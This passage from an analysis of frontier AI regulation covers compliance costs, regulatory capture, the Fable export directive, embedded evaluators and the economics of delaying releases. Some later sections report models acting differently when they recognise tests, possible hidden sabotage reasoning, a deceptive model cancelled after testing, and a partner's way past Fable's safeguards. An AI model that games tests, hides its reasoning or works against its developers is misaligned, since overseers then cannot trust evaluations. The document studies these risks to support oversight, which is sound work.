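Anthropic's framework would require an agency to review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers. The law would at first cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test should stay useful longer than the computation test, since a company that trains more efficiently may still have a huge research budget. But a company must also meet the computation test, so a large spender could escape the law if that threshold became outdated. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

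Checking compliance may also become too slow. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that human experts won't be able to assess AI systems quickly enough and that software will have to do much of the checking. Software could confirm that a company's monitoring stayed on all night, but it is less suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept.

Obsolescence is thus much more an argument against laws with fixed technical details than against regulation in general. Letting an agency change the rules easily would help, but it would also give the agency more discretion and make its requirements harder for companies to predict.

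### Capture by large companies

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, the industry knows more than its regulator, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies may recommend rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers can't.

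*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. It adds that other groups besides AI companies would try to influence a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, so they might press for restrictions that have little to do with safety.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him saying that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for state laws that hurt start-ups. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed a slower pace of development. Sacks, who had left his post by then, dared OpenAI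 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

The record on SB 1047 is the best evidence against the claim that leading AI companies want strict laws to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic sought changes and gave the amended version only qualified support. The laws that passed also put few direct burdens on start-ups. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's main duties apply to only five to eight companies. Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge by adopting a 14-day wait and postponing its next training run.

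Sacks and his critics can both be right, because a company may fight a strict bill and then help write a milder one once it expects some law to pass. It may also sincerely fear a danger and profit from the rule that addresses it. Anthropic's framework, for example, would require companies to watch for "distillation", where a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and would create channels for reporting it. This would help keep dangerous abilities away from careless people, but also protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors.

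The companies' drafts also differ on how much power to give the state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's federal proposal could not block a release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block one. Legislators who relied on only one company's advice might not learn that the other option existed.

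So far, industry influence has mostly weakened the American laws. Legislators in California and New York dropped outside checks from their bills after opponents objected. This kind of capture leaves the public with too little protection, as it did with the FAA and Boeing, and abandoning regulation would not restore that protection.

Legislators can guard against capture without knowing what companies really want. They can exempt small firms, take advice from people with no stake in the outcome, and keep companies from choosing their own examiners. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, that a common industry fund pay them, and that evaluators wait before taking jobs with the companies they examined. These measures would reduce capture, but no agency that depends on the industry for expertise can rule it out.

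### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It examined a strict draft of the EU's law and added up the cost of extra testing inside the company, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. It then compared the total with the investment needed to build a model:

| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
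|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These are rough figures from a group that wanted stricter rules. It assumed that a company would need only five extra staff for three to five months per model. It also counted the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models, which makes compliance look like a smaller share of the investment. But the share stays small under less favourable assumptions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that single runs will cost more than a billion by 2027. If compliance cost ten times the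 group's estimate, or €14 million, it would still be less than 3 percent of a €500 million programme.

The US government's estimate for the Commerce Department's reporting rule was lower still. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) explains that officials expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Even if a lawyer did all of it at $100.61 an hour, the rate California used in a similar assessment, each company would pay about $33,500 a year. Industry groups replied that the estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested $570,000 to $815,500, which would still be under 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

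Official estimates of this kind deserve some scepticism. Rinehart cites a GAO review that found large errors in both directions, including one burden that an agency had underestimated by as much as $270 million. The reporting rule also didn't require new tests, so its cost is a poor guide to what compulsory evaluation would cost.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate covered AI systems in general, many of which cost far less to build than a frontier model.

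Leading companies already do much of what the laws require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that many frontier companies, including Anthropic, already followed. The laws therefore add little cost and little protection, except that they make it harder for a company to drop those practices later.

Delaying a release can cost a company far more than paperwork. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10 percent. A safety gate that held the model back for a month would cost it about $167 million in sales, more than 100 times the highest compliance cost in the table. The company might recover some of those sales later if its rivals had to wait too, though competitors in China might not have to. Users would also wait longer for any benefits from the model. Better drafting can't eliminate these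 losses and delays from a law that holds back releases, so the law has to improve safety enough to justify them.

Regulation can also burden small firms proportionally more, because some compliance costs are the same for everyone. According to The Future Society's figures, compliance takes a share of investment about 19 times as large for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations as for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. Revenue thresholds exempt most small developers, but broader AI rules often apply to ordinary businesses. Rinehart examined Californian privacy rules that could apply to as many as 52,326 companies. Officials estimated that the first risk assessment would cost each business $6,768, but he calculates that a firm hiring a consultant would pay $17,760. This is a serious objection to economy-wide rules, but it doesn't apply to a law limited to a handful of frontier developers.

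Developers who publish their models' weights would pay about as much for tests and documents as anyone else. But a law that required them to be able to withdraw a model after release would in effect ban publishing weights, so legislators may prefer to require more testing beforehand. A revenue threshold may also exempt a developer that gives its models away, however capable they are, because it earns too little from AI. Anthropic's alternative threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover a rich company that gives its models away, but not universities or small non-profits.

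### Political control over releases

A law that gives officials the power to approve models may protect the public, but politicians could also use that power to reward a friendly company, punish a critic or demand changes to what a model will write. If the standards are vague or secret, outsiders can't tell whether safety was the real reason for a decision.

American officials showed in June 2026 how much power they already had. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on early access to models, which expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred even the company's own foreign employees from using the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.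 Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official called the directive "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

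Critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, and they soon relented. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers began to regain access on 1 July.

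On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had received no formal order. It got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls made the "voluntary" process compulsory in practice. The administration reportedly completed its rules for this process in August but did not publish them. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a rival to a company in which his family had invested.

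Free-market groups were also critical. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the compulsory clearance that the June order had ruled out, and the Cato Institute (2026) called the evaluation process "seemingly arbitrary". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly".

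These events weaken the claim that companies are safe from political interference as long as Congress passes no frontier AI law. A new statute could define when the government may stop a release, but it would protect companies only if it also limited the use of older powers, such as export controls, to do the same thing. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whatever its legal basis, and possibly allowing Congress to override the restriction.

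Anthropic's framework, published shortly before the directive, contains several safeguards of its own:

- The agency would have to sue in court, instead of imposing penalties or bans itself.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or an independent evaluator.
- It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.
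- A developer could challenge a decision through a fast-track review by a judge.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable and explain why it left comparable models alone. Anthropic has an interest in these protections, but they would help any company that fell out of favour with a government.

### Flexibility and restraint

An agency needs discretion to keep up with new dangers, but a government can abuse that discretion for political ends. If a law limited the agency to a fixed list of violations, officials might have to ignore a danger that legislators hadn't foreseen. In Fable's case, Amazon's demonstration alone might not have counted as a violation under Anthropic's framework, even if the danger had been as grave as Sacks said.

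Legislators can ease this conflict by giving an agency wide discretion over what companies must test and report, and much less over whose model it may stop. If officials then demand an unnecessary test, they waste some money and time, but they can't shut down a company they dislike. Anthropic's framework would allow temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, and would lift them after a set period unless a court upheld them. A government could still misuse this power for a few weeks, about as long as Fable was offline.

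## Can standards and regulation be combined?

Legislators can combine standards and regulation by making safety standards compulsory and leaving the technical details to people who understand the models, as the EU does with its Code of Practice. The main American proposals differ in who writes the standard, who tests the model and who can block its release. The only arrangement that has started places outside evaluators inside the companies, and it is voluntary.

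| Design | Who writes the standard? | Who tests? | Who can block a release? | How could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised industry body | The industry body, with a federal agency's approval | Companies, the body or outside auditors | The body, with the agency behind it | A few powerful members dominate it |
| Regulatory market | An expert group that the government sets up | Competing private evaluators with licences | An evaluator, by withholding approval | Companies pick the most lenient evaluator |
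| Safe harbour | A certified private body or a state commission | A private verifier | Nobody, but an unapproved company lacks legal protection | Companies do only what earns protection |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, through its conditions | The insurer | In effect the insurer, by refusing cover | The insurer misjudges the risk |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Each company, within legal requirements | The company and an independent evaluator | A court or an agency | Evaluators miss a danger or arrive too late |
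| Embedded evaluators | The company | An outside team working inside the company | Only the company | The company limits access or ends it |

### An industry body under federal supervision

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computation, revenue and research spending to join an industry body. Thomas would make the Frontier Model Forum that body, since it already coordinates work on risk, though it can't currently compel anyone to join or obey it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggested a similar arrangement. It also cited the North American power industry's reliability body, which writes rules to prevent blackouts and answers to a federal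 regulator.

Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would pay for the staff, so the body could offer market salaries. Major rules would go through public comment and need the agency's approval within months. Smaller changes, such as an update to a test, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. This would help keep the rules current, since neither Congress nor a court would have to act each time the models changed.

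Suppose Heron scored above the body's threshold on a biology test. Its makers would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the body could block the release until the company added safeguards. If the company released Heron anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose fines, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing. Heron's makers would not lose customers to the rival by waiting, because the rival would face the same rule.

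A statute would also address the antitrust risk that competitors face when they agree among themselves to hold back products. Brookings notes that in 2014 American antitrust authorities reassured companies that they could share information about cyberthreats. But that statement concerned technical information, and an agreement about release dates would need much clearer legal protection.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas therefore wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He is less worried that members would use the rules to shut out newcomers, because frontier models already cost so much that compliance would add little to the expense. The greater danger is probably that members would agree on weak rules that suit them all. The agency could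 reject such rules only if its staff knew enough to see the problem.

### A market in private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). As Thomas describes it, the government would set up an expert group to write mandatory standards and license private evaluators. The group would set the required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and evaluators would compete to find good ways of checking that models meet it. A company would need a licensed evaluator's approval to deploy a model.

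Thomas doubts that this would save much work, because the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests to tell whether an evaluator's approvals were sound. He would prefer rules about a company's procedures, which are easier to check. But outside certifiers checked procedures in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and researchers found no discernible effect on emissions. Some duplication may therefore be justified. If the group repeated one in five evaluations at random, and its own tests were reliable, an evaluator that wrongly approved five models would have about a two in three chance of being caught.

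Competition also gives evaluators an incentive to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases would remove that incentive. It would also remove much of the competition for customers that makes the scheme a market, though evaluators could still compete for good ratings from the government.

### Standards as a defence in court

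A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it has met an approved standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, proposes one for companies that join a private governing body certified by the government. If one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose its protection. Members would therefore have a reason to watch one another, although Thomas notes that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members.

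California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, takes a similar approach. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary, so a company in a hurry could skip the checks and accept the legal risk.

The protection can also discourage a company from doing more than the standard requires. Suppose a model that meets the standard still has a 6 percent chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders 400, and further tests costing 5 would cut the chance to 2 percent. A company liable for all the harm would run the tests, because they would reduce its expected payments to outsiders by 16. A company with complete immunity would save nothing on outsiders' claims and would probably skip the tests.

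Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for blanket protection from liability in its federal proposal. Anthropic writes that compliance should not bring immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's plan also rules out a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, but leaves legislators to turn that principle into a workable rule. SB 1047 offered a middle course, under which matching the rest of the industry would have counted in a company's favour without settling the case.

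### When insurers can act as regulators

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer by inspecting a plant, charging more for a risky one, or refusing cover until the owner fixes a fault. But insurance can also make customers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the safety gains outweigh the moral hazard, and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

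He finds the most promise in catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the customer. Market pressure does little to prevent these, and a company that could never pay for the damage has less reason to avoid it. Insurance will not fill the gap by itself, because overconfident companies buy too little and insurers avoid risks they can't estimate. Trout therefore argues for a law that makes insurance compulsory, and shows how much depends on its design:

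| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover? | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms? | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions |
| How much cover? | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it? | Almost any insurer | Only financially strong insurers, and none that serves only its parent company |

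Under the weak mandate, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn about the remaining risks from small claims. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives, which would have little reason to challenge their owners. The strong mandate would force an insurer to study the causes of a disaster in advance, because it could not afford the losses from one.

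The ordinary insurance market probably wouldn't offer cover on that scale. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout a year, but cover probably wouldn't be available much above $500 million. He would encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Its members would profit from preventing losses and could lend it engineers. If the companies didn't form one, the government could make insurers pool the risk. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

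Another of Trout's conditions is clear and strict liability. If courts ask only whether a company was careless, an insurer may save more by helping its customers hide evidence than by making them safer. A single insurer for the whole industry might resist better safety practices, because those practices would raise the standard by which courts judged all its customers.

Insurers have also priced some catastrophes badly. Trout finds that they handle known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, reasonably well but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he argues that neither governments nor markets did better, and that insurers could pay people to look for new threats. Even so, a $2 billion policy would cover only 1 percent of a $200 billion loss. Insurance could give a company a well-informed critic with money at stake, but it couldn't compensate most victims of the disasters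 that Amodei fears.

### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models on the example of the Federal Aviation Administration. He compared them to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. His proposal has five parts:

- A qualified third party must test models above a computation threshold for the four risks he had singled out: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.
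- The government can block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only for those four risks and with protection against political favouritism.
- Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects can do the testing.
- Companies must protect their model weights, test their own defences and work with the government against major attackers.
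- Companies must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, a company would publish a report at least every six months on the four risks, including those from any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells. An independent evaluator would see the full report, test the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. The evaluator could criticise the company openly but could not reveal trade secrets. The company would have to hire its first evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

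The framework is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. A new type of airliner needs the agency's approval before it carries passengers, while a company under Anthropic's framework could apparently release a model between two six-monthly reviews without approval. The agency would act only after the release, if it found one of the violations on Anthropic's list. Possible penalties include fines, a ban on further releases until the company corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

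Anthropic presents these powers as a range of options and suggests that legislators could begin with a lighter version. It is unclear whether an agency could also stop a company from using a model internally. A legislature that wanted a true safety gate would have to add a rule barring the release of any covered model until an evaluator has finished its work. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear weapons material more than they resemble aircraft.

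OpenAI's plan is firmer about timing but attaches weaker consequences to the evaluation. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead without a result if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the plan would depend heavily on the centre's staffing. If evaluators were short of time, the public would bear the added risk, whereas a rule requiring approval before release would delay the company instead.

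### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Evaluators had usually tested only the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

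Anthropic has started to carry out the commitment. Six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information.

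That power greatly affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how incomplete the public evidence is, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

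Altman promised similar "employee level" access at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced narrower pilots with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring as well.
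- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House Accord.

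Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that executives had dismissed a warning about monitoring, as reportedly happened to two employees before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

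### Do evaluators need the threat of penalties?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them, and that the monitoring works because of the threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects AI evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

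Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against METR in particular. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

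The main reply to Karpf is that verification has to exist before penalties can work. A regulator can't fine a company for switching off its monitoring unless someone can find out that it did. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. If companies work out now what evaluators need to see, legislators will be able to require a practice that has already been tested.

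METR's record also counts against the idea that companies have simply captured it. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. The review covered a February 2026 report, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access. But the criticism did not stop Anthropic from launching a product. Nobody yet knows whether a company would keep giving access to an evaluator whose findings delayed an important model.

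Karpf is therefore right about what voluntary access can't guarantee, but his objection is a reason to keep the evaluators and add penalties. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would treat giving an evaluator too little time or access as a violation in itself, and the agency could seek a fine or a ban on further releases.

### Money, staff and models that recognise tests

All of these designs need testers who are willing to give a company bad news. An evaluator that depends on one company's fees risks losing them if it fails that company's model. The common industry fund that Anthropic suggests would remove that risk. The insurer under Trout's strong mandate would have its own reason to report problems, because it would lose money if it wrongly judged a company safe.

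Financial ties can take other forms. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That money could train many evaluators, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent ones.

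Qualified testers are scarce. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic has six people. Khan writes that there are no certified assessors for frontier models yet, and no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. She warns that Congress could override state laws at once while the federal replacement took years to build, leaving a period with neither in force. Since there are only about five leading American developers, she suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

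More staff wouldn't stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research lists this among the main limits of testing a finished model, and found in earlier work with OpenAI that awareness of being tested affects what models do. A model could pass every required test and still misbehave in ordinary use, whether a government agency, an insurer or a private evaluator ran the tests.

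Embedded evaluators can partly address this problem, because they can examine what a model did when nobody had set up a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to look for sabotage during training and in OpenAI's daily internal use of its models, and to investigate whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers. If a model can hide such reasoning, a clean record from months of internal use will be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

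## Is there a good case for slowing releases?

There is a good case for delaying a model when its release could cause severe harm that nobody can undo, and when its developer has specific work left to do that would reduce the danger. The case for slowing every release by a fixed time is weaker, because every delay has a cost and only some delays make people safer. The general argument has four premises:

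1. Companies release models earlier than is best for society.
2. Extra time before release lowers the risk of serious harm.
3. The lower risk is worth more than the benefits people lose by waiting.
4. Slowing down doesn't simply hand the lead to less careful developers.

### Do companies release too early?

Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to release early, and the OpenAI emails about rushed tests suggest that they sometimes act on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with a theoretical economic model, in which a firm that counts only its own share of the possible damage adopts a risky technology too soon.

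Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that economists who study innovation usually worry about the opposite problem, that companies release products too late. A company that charges $20 for something worth $100 to the customer ignores the other $80 when it decides how soon to sell it. Both the benefits and the harms of AI fall partly on people outside the company, so a company that ignores them could release a model too late as well as too early. The premise that companies release too early is most secure for models that could cause a catastrophe, where outsiders could lose far more than customers would gain, and much less secure for a slightly better writing assistant.

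### What developers could do with more time

In 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly.

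Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether they reliably did what their developers intended) to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

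This is a good answer about technical research, but it doesn't address the letter's own plan. Companies didn't need a deceptive model to write safety protocols or arrange audits. No company had published a safety framework when the letter appeared, and in late 2026 the signatories of the White House Accord were still only promising to appoint outside auditors. Six months of work on both in 2023 might have been useful. But a pause that comes too early can do lasting damage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) warns that people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

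Amodei's extra year or two would come from slower development, whereas a company that delays only the release has already built the model and can use the time to finish its tests and repair its safeguards. Bostrom argues that safety work achieves most once the model exists, because researchers can study the actual system instead of extrapolating from weaker ones, and can use it to help with the research. He assumes that safety work would advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and then with diminishing returns. He therefore favours reaching a new capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

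Bostrom is writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and his phases are not based on measurements. But his reasoning also applies to more ordinary cases. Heron's makers need one more month to finish their safeguards against pathogen design. Finishing them is a defined task with an end date, a much better reason to wait than a general hope that more time will help.

In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best policy is to release early if the system keeps passing and to wait while it keeps failing. Bostrom assumes crude tests that can usually identify a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change the decision. OpenAI let them when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra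 after tests revealed deception, but in 2024 it set the launch date for GPT-4o before the tests began.

### Time for defenders to prepare

A delay can also help people outside the company. When a company releases a model that finds software flaws, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Defenders then have to find and fix every serious flaw and persuade users to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

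Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software, and the software's maintainers can fix 100 a week. If they get the model ten weeks before attackers do, they can fix all the flaws in time. If everyone gets it at once, 900 will still be open a week after release. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders some advantage of this kind in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

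Gans describes preparation as a form of insurance, since it reduces the damage if harm occurs. His examples include spending on cybersecurity, education and tools against misinformation. He also suggests an archive of genuine historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so people could later expose AI-made forgeries. It is most useful if someone builds it before convincing forgeries are common.

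The argument applies only where defenders can do something useful during the delay. If the company locks the model away from everyone, software maintainers can't use it to find flaws. The delay must also be long enough. Programmers can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a delay of a few months offers little protection against an engineered pathogen. Bostrom adds that a pause can prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI that a better model would help them counter.

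### What a six-month delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile only if the added safety is worth more than the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a model would bring society $2 billion of benefits a month and that a bad outcome would cost $500 billion. A six-month delay would cost $12 billion in lost benefits, which is 2.4 percent of $500 billion. The delay would therefore be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the bad outcome by more than 2.4 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to less than 2.6 percent.

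Another month of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the first month of safety work would cut it by 2 points, the second by 0.7 and the third by 0.2. The company should wait two months and then release, even though some risk remains, because the third month would cost $2 billion and prevent only $1 billion of expected harm.

The result depends heavily on the size of the possible loss:

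| Cost of the bad outcome | Cut needed for a one-month delay | Cut needed for a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4 points | 24 points |
| $500 billion | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| $5 trillion | 0.04 points | 0.24 points |

If the possible loss is in the trillions, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies waiting. But nobody can measure a change of 0.24 points in the chance of a catastrophe. No existing test could show whether a six-month delay would achieve it, so supporters and opponents of delay can each assume the answer that favors their side. Concrete evidence about a particular model, such as a missing safeguard or a failed test, is therefore more useful than a general estimate of risk.

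The case for waiting is stronger when a release can't be undone. Suppose the company hosts the model and could withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, limiting the loss to $50 billion. A six-month delay would then have to cut the risk by 24 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the risk was only 5 percent. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so the whole $500 billion is at stake and a cut of 2.4 points is enough.

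Waiting also has what economists call option value, because a company that holds a model back can still release it later. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of causing the $500 billion loss, and six months of testing would catch three quarters of dangerous models. The testing would cut the chance to 1 percent and save $15 billion on average, $3 billion more than the delay costs. For the hosted model, the same testing would save only $1.5 billion.

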